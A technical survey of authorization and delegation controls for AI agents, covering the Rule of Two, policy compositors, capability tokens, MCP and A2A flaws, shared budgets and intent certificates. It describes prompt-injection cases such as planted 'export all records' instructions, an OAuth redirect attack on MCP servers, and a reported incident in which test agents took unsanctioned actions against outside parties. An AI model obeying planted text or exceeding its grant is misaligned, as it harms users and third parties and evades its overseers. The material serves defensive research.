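The rule can be restrictive because one tool may bring in two properties at once. An inbox is private and anyone can write to it, so an email assistant has two properties after opening its first message and can't reply without supervision. Web access also brings in two, because a page contains a stranger's text and the request for it can carry data out in the URL. Willison points out that data can leave even through a link the user is given to click.

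How much work the rule prevents depends on how strictly a developer defines the properties. One of Meta's solutions for an email assistant lets it send only to trusted recipients. Under that reading, the office assistant could write to Alice after opening a record with planted text, as long as the host enforces the address. This avoids the refusal that the ceiling of Parkinson and colleagues could cause. However, the planted text could still distort the summary Alice receives.

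The properties also have to stay attached to the session after the agent gives up the access that introduced them. Otherwise an agent could read a private repository, give up that permission, and then get permission to publish while the private text is still in its context. In the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, the attacked assistant loses its temporary access to private code when the budget runs out. Fifteen minutes later, it asks for permission to open a public pull request, and the issuer refuses because the session has included sensitive data.

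For this to work, an agent must not be able to clear its own history. In this design, only the issuer can create a session, which it does when an owner starts a task, and sub-agents inherit the properties of the session that created them. The design relies on the assumption that the session's context, memory and caches disappear when it ends, which would not be true of an assistant that saves notes for next time.

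Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session if the order is safe. An agent might browse the web first, then use internal systems with its ability to communicate switched off. It may have read a planted instruction by then, but it cannot send anything out. It cannot regain that ability in the same session, so a person or another process has to deliver the result.

### Counting what an agent has disclosed

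The Rule of Two limits which kinds of access an agent can combine, but not how much it uses them. An agent with access to a private calendar and a way to send messages has only two of the properties, so the rule allows it. The agent can still send several messages, each within the user's consent, that together disclose more than the user agreed to share.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with a calendar task that set a limit on total disclosure. They ran Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, 60 times under each of three conditions. Every action in every run passed its local check. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that added up disclosures and refused any action that would push the total over the limit, it never exceeded the limit.

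The intent guard made little difference because each disclosure, such as offering one more free slot, looked consistent with arranging a meeting. The cumulative guard did not stop any of 60 harmless runs or 60 runs of a version with a clean intent, but with samples of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The guard's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the guard counted the same quantity that the researchers used to define failure. Pandey and colleagues themselves treat the result as confirmation that the guard works as designed. The more informative finding is that the unguarded agent failed in more than a third of runs and that checking intent did not measurably help. Anyone deploying the guard would also have to decide what counts as a unit of disclosure and how many units to allow.

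A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any condition. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stayed within a narrow sharing window in all 10 runs, though that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The permissions allowed the failure in each case, so the difference came from the models' behaviour. An organisation that relies on such behaviour has to retest it whenever it changes the model.

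### Merging the policies of several tools

A limit on disclosure covers one danger in one task. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) tries to address combinations of tools in general. It cites a study by Wu and colleagues of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The paper's system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, merges the policies of all the tools an agent requests and decides whether to start the session.

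Every tool has a six-part policy. The first part gives the highest sensitivity of data the tool handles, on a scale from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. The next four record whether the data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, which network zones the tool may run in, and how long a session may last. The sixth sets security controls from a US government catalogue to *allow*, *restrict* or *deny*.

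The compositor merges these policies in four steps. It first looks for direct contradictions, such as one tool that forbids sending data out alongside another that operates on the public internet. It then takes the strictest setting of each control that appears in any policy. Next, it merges the rules on data. The session's sensitivity becomes

C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ),

where C₀ is the sensitivity of the input and the other terms are the ratings of the tools. If any tool forbids sending data out, so does the whole session, and only network zones common to all the tools remain. Data rated Confidential or higher also cannot share a session with a tool that sends data out. Finally, the compositor checks the merged flow of data against every control set to *deny*. If the tools pass, the session gets the shortest lifetime that any of them allows.

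Adding a tool can tighten the merged policy but not loosen it, because a maximum cannot fall when its set gains a member, a minimum cannot rise, and an intersection cannot grow. The compositor still has to check all the tools together, not only in pairs. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The guarantee applies only to the rules, so an additional tool that passes the check still gives the agent new abilities. The compositor can refuse a session because of a tool that the agent never uses, which gives developers a reason to request only the tools they need.

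Schneider and colleagues applied the first phase to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The *clearance* mode requires every tool's rating to match the session's highest sensitivity. The *taint* mode drops this requirement but keeps the other checks.

| Combinations refused | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies (120) | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Sets of three policies (560) | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
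| Sets of three tools (4,960) | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These percentages do not measure how much real work the compositor would prevent, because Schneider and colleagues counted every possible combination equally, whether or not any task needs it. The totals also depend on how their policies are spread over the four levels. The clearance check alone accounts for 91 of the 95 refused pairs, and it would refuse none if every tool in the catalogue had the same rating.

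Both modes block some useful combinations of tools. The catalogue includes 22 tools modelled on those of a working coding agent. It rates the file-reading tool Confidential and the shell tool Restricted, so clearance mode does not let an agent hold both. Taint mode allows that combination, but neither mode lets an agent that can read files also search the web. A programmer who wants an agent to look up a library's documentation while editing code would have to split the work between sessions.

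The compositor handles the office task less well, because in either mode it rejects any combination of the email tool with another policy. If the assistant asks to read Confidential records and send email, clearance mode rejects the request because the email tool has a lower rating, and taint mode rejects it because it combines Confidential data with a way to send data out. Rating the records as Internal would not help, because the email policy sets a boundary control to *deny*. As published, the rule appears to reject even the email tool alone. The office could relax these controls, but no policy names a recipient, so the restriction to Alice would be lost.

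A second phase tracks the data an agent actually opens. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data, and then tries to upload a file to a cloud service. The compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. By the catalogue's ratings, however, the first phase would have refused this set of tools in both modes, so the example illustrates what the second phase could do alone. The second phase would let the same agent upload files as long as it had opened only public data, which is closer to what the office needs.

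Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness because an organisation can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but cannot take back a leak. This argument is sound for salaries and medical records but weaker for routine work, where people who meet constant refusals may lower a tool's rating until the refusals stop. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that tool developers already have an incentive to write permissive policies, and they want a central security team to set minimum ratings.

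### Combinations spread over several agents

An organisation can split work across sessions so that no single session contains a forbidden combination, but the sessions can still recreate it together. Suppose one agent reads the approved records and writes drafts to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and sends email. Neither could leak the records alone. But if the first agent follows an instruction planted in a record, it can write private data into the folder, and the second can email it out. Brewer and Nash's two consultants could have passed information through the oil company's files in the same way.

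Sharing session properties between an agent and its sub-agents solves part of this problem. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when data passes to an agent under a different owner. The compositor can assign a sensitivity to a new session's input, but somebody has to supply the correct value when one agent hands its work to the next.

Parisel proposes looking for such combinations before the agents run, by drawing a graph of which agents can influence one another. Two agents can have a link if one can write to a resource the other reads, or if they can exchange messages directly. A link stays in the graph only if a score reaches a threshold θ that the organisation chooses. The score reflects how far apart the resources lie in the organisation's hierarchy. For resources whose lowest common unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is

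2^−(2*D*+1),

multiplied by a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Resources that share only the top level are therefore 1/2 apart before weighting, compared with 1/8 for two resources that share a department one level down. The score is the largest such distance between the actions that count for that link.

For a shared resource, the calculation compares what the first agent can write with what the second can read. If both can access only the draft folder in these ways, the distance is zero, and any positive threshold removes the link even though private data could pass through the folder. Parisel leaves that exchange to local access controls. If the two agents can also message each other, the calculation includes everything either is allowed to do, so access to the records and to the mail service both count. Whether the analysis includes the same leak can therefore depend on how the agents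 communicate.

Parisel also includes *gatekeeping*, where an agent cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. An ordinary review of the first agent's permissions might find nothing wrong. The graph identifies arrangements worth checking, but a link does not prove that data has passed or that one agent controls the other. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented organisation, so how often the method would give false warnings in a real one is unknown.

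### When nobody has written the policy

All these methods need someone to state which combined results are forbidden. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which nobody had done this fully. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools they needed, but it had not told them to use the access only for that.

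In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, including some directed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The agents did not break out of their isolated test environment, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm outside it. Open access also allowed agents in separate runs to exchange information, although working together was not part of the exercise.

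*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, unlike a containment failure, where an agent defeats the controls around it. The incident only partly fits Pandey and colleagues' definition, because some individual steps broke rules. AISI's network controls allowed the agents' traffic, but GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service.

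The agents were allowed to contact almost any service on the internet, while the exercise called for downloading tools. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of exercise. It also plans to stop granting internet access by default and to require a justification each time.

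## Delegated authority and the confused deputy

AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and some of the agents used that access against people outside the exercise. Any program that works with somebody else's authority can use it for a purpose the owner never intended. The best-known account of this concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

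### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory, SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file named STAT in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX.

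SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A customer once entered BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had applied its rules correctly. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence for the statistics, and its request to the operating system didn't show which one it was relying on. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that uses authority it received from one party to carry out the request of another party who lacks that authority.

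Adding checks to the compiler doesn't solve the problem. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX might contain other sensitive files. It could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have a good reason to put it there. The compiler's developers would have to keep their own copy of the company's access policy and update it whenever somebody added a file.

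### Authority that comes with the name

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which applies automatically to whatever a program tries to do. The compiler supplied only a file name, and the operating system accepted any of the compiler's rights that covered that file. GNU's short definition, *confused deputy*, attributes the problem to separating designation (saying which thing you mean) from authorization.

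A capability both identifies one object and carries the right to use it. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, shows how this would work for the compiler. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a handle, which is a reference to that open file. The compiler writes its debugging output through this handle and can use a separate one for the statistics. If the launcher has only the customer's rights, it cannot open BILL and therefore has no handle for it to pass to the compiler.

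An OAuth token for sending mail resembles the compiler's licence because the host attaches the token to any message the model writes, regardless of what text led the model to write it. A capability for the office task would instead allow the model only to send one summary to Alice, with the recipient fixed in the capability.

### Does the story fit prompt injection?

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. A stranger who writes "also copy Bob" in a record has no right to send mail from the user's account, but the assistant does. If the assistant follows that instruction, the stranger has used the user's authority, much as the customer used the compiler's.

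One recommendation is to keep two graphs. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. Before each call, the system should check whether the agent has the authority to make it and whether the content that prompted the call is allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

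The comparison is imperfect, however. Tymshare could have stopped its customer by checking the customer's own rights before writing the debugging file. The same check would not stop the assistant, because the user is probably allowed to write to Bob, even though they didn't ask the assistant to do so. A defence therefore needs information about the task as well as the user's rights.

Capabilities also help the compiler more than they help an agent, because the compiler's code can always send statistics through one handle and debugging output through the other. An agent's model chooses which capability to use after reading text that may include the stranger's instruction. If the assistant holds one capability for writing to Alice and another for writing to Bob, that instruction may still lead it to choose Bob's.

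Wei and Xiong prove that untrusted text cannot cause an effect outside the grant if every call is checked against the grant and the check covers every effect the call could have. The text can still influence which permitted effects occur. A grant that covers only Alice therefore stops the message to Bob, but if the grant covers both, the text can influence who receives the message.

The comparison supports the practical conclusion that narrow authority limits the damage a confused agent can do, although the agent may still be confused. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), like Meta's Rule of Two, concentrates on what an injected agent has the authority to do.

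### A token that can only get narrower

Authority is often delegated more than once. In the office task, the user delegates authority to the assistant, which delegates to a second agent that reviews the draft. Each agent should receive less authority than its delegator has. Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that can only be narrower than the original.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens designed for this. Anyone who holds one can add a caveat, a condition that every later use must satisfy. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with text to produce a short signature. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the signature.

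Suppose one office server stores the documents and sends the mail. It creates a token with identifier *id* and signs it using a secret key *K*. The user's software adds a caveat before passing the token to the assistant, and the assistant adds another before passing it to the reviewer:

| Holder | Caveats on the token | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| User | none | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| Assistant | *c*₁: read the approved records, edit the draft, send mail only to Alice, until 17:00 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
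| Reviewer | *c*₁ and *c*₂: only read the draft, until 14:30 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |

Each signature is the key for the next. The reviewer receives *id*, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. If the reviewer tries to open one of the approved records, the server recalculates the signatures from *K* and confirms that *s*₂ is genuine. It then checks the request against both caveats. The request satisfies the first but not the second, so the server refuses it.

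If the reviewer deletes *c*₂, it must present *s*₁, which it cannot calculate from *s*₂. Adding a caveat that permits writing until 18:00 would have no effect, because the server still applies *c*₁ and *c*₂. The reviewer can do only what the user's account, *c*₁ and *c*₂ all allow. The assistant can create the narrower token without contacting the server.

Wei and Xiong extend this idea to whole grants. A delegated grant may permit only a subset of the original's effects, and it must keep all the original's obligations and conditions but can add more. These rules apply to each delegation, so they also hold between the first and last grants in a chain of any length. But each enforcement point has to understand the conditions, and a service should reject a token with a caveat it does not understand.

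Attenuation is also optional, since the cryptography prevents anyone from widening a token but does not require the holder to narrow it. A careless assistant could give the reviewer its own token unchanged, with access to the records and the ability to write to Alice.

Macaroons have another weakness when used across organisations. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that a service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one. Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one.

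In ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can issue a narrower token. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the OAuth Token Exchange standard as recording the chain of delegation, and Muruaga explains how its tokens can list the successive parties. Prakash's claim that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the delegation is therefore too strong. Muruaga makes the narrower and more accurate criticism that recording who passed authority to whom does not reduce that authority at each step.

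### Five ways to bind a delegated agent

Several projects have tried to build delegation for agents on such tokens. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from the web's existing login systems. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, signed by the user, authorizes that agent to act. The third token refers to the other two and can set a scope and an expiry time. A service can then verify which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents and what that person allowed.

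One proposal is to have a language model turn a user's plain-language limits into structured rules, which the user reviews. The same approach could apply when one agent delegates to another. For example, a project-management agent might ask an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent would reply with its interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, for the user or the first agent to approve. Enforcement is the weak point because, if an outside service holds the data, that service must apply the rules. The company that handles the logins could also build a profile of the agent's activity across services.

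Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) puts the whole delegation chain into one Biscuit-based token. In Prakash's example, a person authorizes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, to use search and email tools with a budget of 500 cents. The orchestrator delegates to a research agent and limits it to the search tool and 100 cents. The orchestrator must also state why it is delegating, in this case for a query about climate policy trends. The search server verifies every signature and limit before it returns results, and the research agent can then add a signed record of what it did and spent.

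Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six kinds repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke AIP rules that such tokens lack, a limit on the number of delegations and a requirement to state a reason. AIP checks only that the reason is not blank, so an agent can give a false one. The added delay is small, about 2.4 milliseconds in a task that took 2.7 seconds.

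Zhou and Zhang describe two other approaches. CAPMAS selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task, then uses macaroons to prevent further delegation from widening it. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests and limits the number of requests.

Muruaga's Bounded Agents keeps the delegation record in infrastructure outside the model. A scope *S* has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the delegating agent's scope with the one that goes with the recipient's role:

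*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Suppose the assistant may read, edit and send the approved records and the draft, while the reviewer's role lets it read and annotate drafts and an archive. When the assistant delegates to the reviewer, the reviewer keeps only the permissions they share, so it can only read the draft. It cannot use the archive because the assistant has no access to it. It is also barred from every combination forbidden to either agent. The infrastructure calculates these limits, so a careless assistant cannot pass on too much access.

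To test the system against an attacker who had already taken over the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, attempts to send data out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the system and never with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. With the system, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

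The zero is stronger evidence of enforcement than of coverage. Muruaga's proof applies only if somebody has listed every forbidden combination and the system decides on requests one at a time. The rules also apply to types of action and don't check the arguments of individual calls, so Bounded Agents cannot distinguish "send to Alice" from "send to Bob" unless an organisation defines them as separate types of action.

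| Approach | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | user, agent and signed scope | whether outside services enforce the scope |
| AIP | scope, expiry and stated reason at each delegation | total spending, misuse within the scope |
| CAPMAS | a scope chosen for the task, which can only narrow | whether the chosen scope fits the task |
| SAGA | contact between agents and their later requests | whether services enforce the limits |
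| Bounded Agents | scope, budgets and forbidden combinations | arguments of calls, combinations nobody listed |

None of these mechanisms can detect whether an agent is using a permitted action for the user's benefit. Muruaga adds a check against a task declared at the start, which reduced several other kinds of attack but did not eliminate them.

### What MCP and A2A authorize

Most deployed agents rely on the authorization in the protocols that connect them. MCP now treats a tool server as an OAuth resource server, a service that accepts access tokens. Zhou and colleagues trace this development from March 2025, when OAuth became the required framework. The June revision required servers to check that a token had been issued for them, so that a token for a calendar server would not work at a mail server. The November revision changed how client applications identify themselves, making published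 descriptions preferable to registration on the spot.

These rules protect the connection between a client and a server. Prakash notes that when an orchestrator delegates to a specialist, which then calls an MCP tool, OAuth authenticates the last connection but does not record the delegation behind it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. An agent publishes an Agent Card describing itself, which other agents can use to find it and send it tasks. They receive progress reports and results without seeing how it works internally. This helps companies keep their systems private, but it also means the delegating agent can't see which tools or further agents the other one uses.

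According to Wei and Xiong, a signed Agent Card establishes who an agent claims to be but does not limit the authority another agent passes to it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists validating Agent Cards at scale as an open problem. A research extension, cA2A, adds a record of each delegation and tokens whose authority can only narrow as they are passed on. Wei and Xiong report that its developers checked this narrowing on 5,400 generated chains, with an overhead of about 0.22 milliseconds per delegation.

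The Agentic AI Foundation has housed both protocols since August 2026, but Wei and Xiong find that neither has standard fields for passing a grant's detailed conditions from one service to the next. The US standards agency NIST has started a project on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that both the project and industry guidelines cite the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies.

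### What the servers actually enforce

Many MCP servers do not follow even the existing rules. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of remote servers had no authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and only 30.45% used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws across 119 OAuth servers. They started with the 1,118 servers that let client applications register automatically, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, such as those behind company access controls. Because this was not a random sample, the result shows that flaws are common among servers open to automatic registration but can't establish the rate among all OAuth servers.

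Automatic registration was also the most common source of flaws, affecting 96.6% of the servers tested. In one attack, the attacker registers an application and specifies an address they control as the destination for login results. The attacker then persuades a user to follow an authorization link. When the user logs in to the genuine service, it sends the authorization code to the attacker's address. The code can give the attacker access to the user's account, even though the user and the service both followed the normal procedure.

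Such access can extend beyond the MCP server. In 81 of the 119 cases, the server also obtained authorization to use another service for the user, such as the note-taking application Notion. A flaw in the authorization for the MCP server can then expose the user's account on the other service. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that servers accepted the faulty requests, but for ethical reasons they did not go on to access real users' data.

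Other surveys give different figures. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 servers had authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but that count includes servers that use fixed tokens or keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The surveys selected servers in different ways, so the differences do not show a trend. *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that run operating-system commands without requiring authentication. An attacker can send commands to these tools directly, without a confused deputy.

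### Two permissions to buy one item

Even when each token is perfectly enforced, several agents can together exceed a limit they share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the search to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Attenuation does not prevent this because it compares each delegated limit with the original. If the original limit is *B* and the agents spend *a* and *b*, attenuation ensures *a* ≤ *B* and *b* ≤ *B*, but the user needed *a* + *b* ≤ *B*. AIP has this gap because its budgets cap individual tokens, and Prakash leaves the total to the software running the agents. In Bounded Agents, a sub-agent inherits a record of what its parent has spent. But if the parent has spent nothing, two sub-agents could each start with the full allowance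 unless the system keeps one running total for both.

The orchestrator could divide the limit beforehand by letting only one agent buy, but that works badly if the other agent finds the item. A shared record of purchases is more flexible, but checking and updating it in separate steps creates a race condition. Both agents might see that one purchase remains before either records its own, and both would then buy.

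Atomic reservation combines the check and the update into one indivisible step. The system tracks *r*, the amount reserved for purchases in progress, and *c*, the amount already spent. It accepts a new reservation only if *r* + *c*, including that reservation, would not exceed *B*. In the example, where *B* is 1, the first agent's reservation raises *r* to 1, so the system refuses the second. If the purchase succeeds, *r* returns to 0 and *c* becomes 1. If it definitely fails, *r* returns to 0 and the second agent can try again.

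Wei and Xiong prove that this keeps spending within the limit however many agents take part, as long as the shared record is available and services can recognise repeated requests or report their outcomes. The guarantee covers a single task, so someone who splits a goal into *n* tasks, each with its own limit *B*, could spend *nB*. To address this, Wei and Xiong also propose a running budget for each user.

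A timeout complicates the accounting because the shop may have completed the purchase even though the first agent received no reply. If the agent sends the order again, it could buy a second item. Many services address this by accepting an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the shop does not repeat an order whose identifier it has already received.

This works well for conventional programs that resend the same request. An agent may respond to the timeout by changing the order, splitting it in two or trying another shop. Zhou and Zhang observe that the new attempt may no longer carry the original identifier, and that no single shop can detect the duplication. The system running the agents has to recognise that both attempts are for the same purchase.

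While the outcome of the first order is unknown, releasing the amount reserved for it could allow a second purchase, but keeping it reserved could prevent the user from buying anything. Wei and Xiong count the amount as spent until the shop confirms the outcome. This protects the budget, but the task may stall if the shop has no way to report what happened.

### Taking authority back

A user who changes her mind during a task may be able to stop only some of the assistant's actions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish these actions by how far each has progressed. If the assistant has not yet sent a request, the system can block it. Once a service has received the request, revoking the assistant's credential does not cancel it, so the user can stop it only if the service offers cancellation. After the service has acted, a refund might make up for an unwanted purchase, but there is no similar remedy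 for a message the recipient has already read.

Revocation can also be slow to reach every service. The first version of AIP has no full revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour, so a stolen token could remain useful for most of that time. Wei and Xiong instead give each grant a version number and refuse new actions under an old version, which requires services to check the current version before they act. They would also require fresh human approval before any action with irreversible effects, such as a disclosure.

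Revoking authorization is harder when users share an agent. If two assistants working for different users have each authorized the same reviewer, and one user withdraws her authorization, disabling the reviewer would interrupt the other user's work, but leaving everything in place would ignore the withdrawal. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, represents delegations as links in a graph and removes only the link the user revoked. The reviewer remains available as long as at least one independent chain of authorization still leads to it.

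Even after the link is removed, the reviewer knows what they learned from it. Likewise, revoking the assistant's access does not delete the copy of the salary table that the hosted service already has. Limiting what happens to the salaries next requires rules that apply to the data itself.

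## User intent as a basis for permission

A delegation token can show that the assistant has permission to send a table to the hosted service, but not whether the user's request justifies sending it. Intent-based access control allows an action only if the agent's standing permissions cover it and the user's current request justifies it.

### From purposes to requests

Database researchers developed a similar test, purpose-based access control, in the 2000s. Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li set it out for relational databases in 2008. An administrator marks each item of data with the purposes for which people may and may not use it. A shop might let its staff use customers' addresses for delivery but not for marketing. Every query includes a purpose, which the database compares with the marks on the data. A delivery program and a marketing program can therefore run the same query and get different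 answers.

Each query needs a stated purpose. A developer can state it once for a conventional program with a single job, but an agent's job changes with each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore derives a short-lived purpose from the request itself.

Supporters of intent-based control point to incidents in which every permission was valid. *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a large retailer whose automation agent could read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. The agent combined these permissions in a way nobody had foreseen, causing accounting errors serious enough to attract regulators. Nobody had stolen a credential or broken a firewall rule. Banerjee does not name the retailer or explain what the agent did, so the example is weak evidence for the argument.

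A valid credential shows that somebody once approved a type of action. The office may have let its assistant export records because some tasks require it, but that approval doesn't show whether today's request for a summary requires an export. Banerjee therefore proposes that agents declare their task in a form that services can verify. Before a sensitive action, a policy engine would check whether the agent's actions so far fit that task and whether the permission it requests is broader than the task needs.

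### What counts as intent

Zhu and Wang distinguish three kinds of intent that a system can record, since no computer can inspect what a user privately meant. Expressed intent is the request as the user typed it, inferred intent is a program's interpretation of that request, and authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the organisation's standing policy permits.

Suppose a user writes, "Summarize this period's records and send them to Alice." This sentence is the expressed intent. A program might take "them" to mean the records, although the user meant the summary. If the office allows the assistant to email summaries but not records, the authorized intent under that reading includes summarizing the records but not emailing them. The policy prevents a leak but doesn't correct the misreading, so Alice receives nothing.

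Intent also differs from purpose. A purpose is a lasting reason for holding data or running an agent, such as office reporting, while an intent belongs to one request. A message to Bob might fit the purpose of office reporting even though the user asked to message only Alice. A user might also sincerely ask the reporting assistant to plan a holiday, which is outside the purpose the office installed it for.

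A user's intent has to become a rule before software can enforce it, and the rule may not match what the user wanted. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) describes this gap using two sets of operations for a declared purpose *P*: *A*(*P*), which the mechanism permits, and *I*(*P*), which the purpose is meant to permit. The rule is sound if it permits only intended operations (*A*(*P*) ⊆ *I*(*P*)) and complete if it permits all of them (*A*(*P*) ⊇ *I*(*P*)). A payment rule, for example, might specify a merchant, a maximum amount and a time window. A proof can compare the rule with the declared *I*(*P*), but it can't show that the declaration matches what the user wanted.

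### A certificate for one request

Zhu and Wang store the interpretation of a request in an intent certificate, a temporary record on the server. Their prototype adds certificates to OpenPort, a gateway that holds the standing policy and turns many proposed changes into drafts for a person to review.

Suppose the office's standing policy lets the assistant read, export, create and delete records, and the user asks it to "summarize this period's records". The gateway takes the request only from the user's authenticated message. It ignores attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies, so text in those places cannot directly add anything to the certificate. A classifier, which may be a set of rules or a language model, then fills in the main fields:

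- allowed kinds of action: read, summarize
- resources: records from the current period
- effects: no export and no changes to data

The certificate also contains a confidence score, an expiry time and identifiers that prevent another user or application from reusing it. One of Zhu and Wang's examples expires after five minutes.

The gateway now decides which tools to show the model:

| Tool | Standing policy | Certificate | Model sees it |
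|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | allows | allows | yes |
| Export records | allows | excludes | no |
| Create a record | allows | excludes | no |
| Delete a record | allows | excludes | no |

Hiding a tool does not fully prevent its use, because a model may know or guess its name. Suppose one of the records contains the instruction "export all records", and the model calls the export tool anyway. The gateway allows a call to tool *t* with arguments *x* only if

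Standing(*t*, *x*) ∧ Valid(*C*) ∧ Consistent(*C*, *t*, *x*, *ê*).

Here *C* is the certificate and *ê* is the gateway's estimate of what the call could do. The export passes the standing policy and the certificate is still valid, but exporting is not among the allowed kinds of action, so the gateway refuses the call and returns the code "agent.intent_tool_mismatch". It would also refuse a call that used the permitted reading tool to fetch records outside the current period.

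A certificate can remove permissions but never add them. If it could add them, anyone who misled the classifier could gain new access. Users can also sincerely want something their organisation forbids, such as deleting the company's accounts, and a clear request does not give the assistant permission to do it.

Some requests need more than one certificate. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", Zhu and Wang would issue one certificate for finding and showing the records, and another for deletion after the user has chosen a record. A single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still searching.

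### What the certificate guarantees

Zhu and Wang prove two properties under different assumptions. The first is that a certificate cannot extend an agent's authority beyond the standing policy. The gateway always applies the standing policy as well, so this property holds even if the classifier is wrong or an attacker controls it, provided that every call goes through the gateway.

The other property is that an executed action stays within the user's request. This also requires a certificate no broader than the request and an effect estimate that covers everything the tool will do. If the classifier interprets "this period" as the whole year, the gateway will allow the assistant to read a year's records. If the reading tool secretly sends a copy to an outside company, the data will leave even if the certificate matches the request exactly.

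The added benefit of intent-based control therefore depends on interpreting the request correctly. If the interpretation is too broad, the standing policy still protects the user, but it would do so without certificates.

### How well models wrote certificates

Zhu and Wang tested the full system on 34 synthetic tasks, of which 12 were legitimate and 22 contained an attack or an ambiguity. Three open-weight models attempted each task three times. The models wrote the certificates and chose the tool calls, which then went through the gateway.

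None of the 198 attacked or ambiguous runs ended in an unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, which Zhu and Wang call unsafe accepted authority. This happened in 9.1% of runs with Llama-3.3-70B, 24.2% with GPT-OSS-120B and 27.3% with Qwen3-Next-80B. No draft took effect, but each would wait in a queue where a hurried reviewer might approve it.

In 24 of the 40 cases, the attack increased the amount in a record the user had asked to create, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, tools disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the right kinds of action, such as reading, 73–85% of the time but the exact resources only 18–58% of the time.

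The system was not very useful in this test. None of the 108 legitimate runs finished the task without review, and only 36 produced a draft that a reviewer could approve. In 67 of the other 72, the model's call had an invalid tool name or invalid arguments, so the certificates were not the main obstacle.

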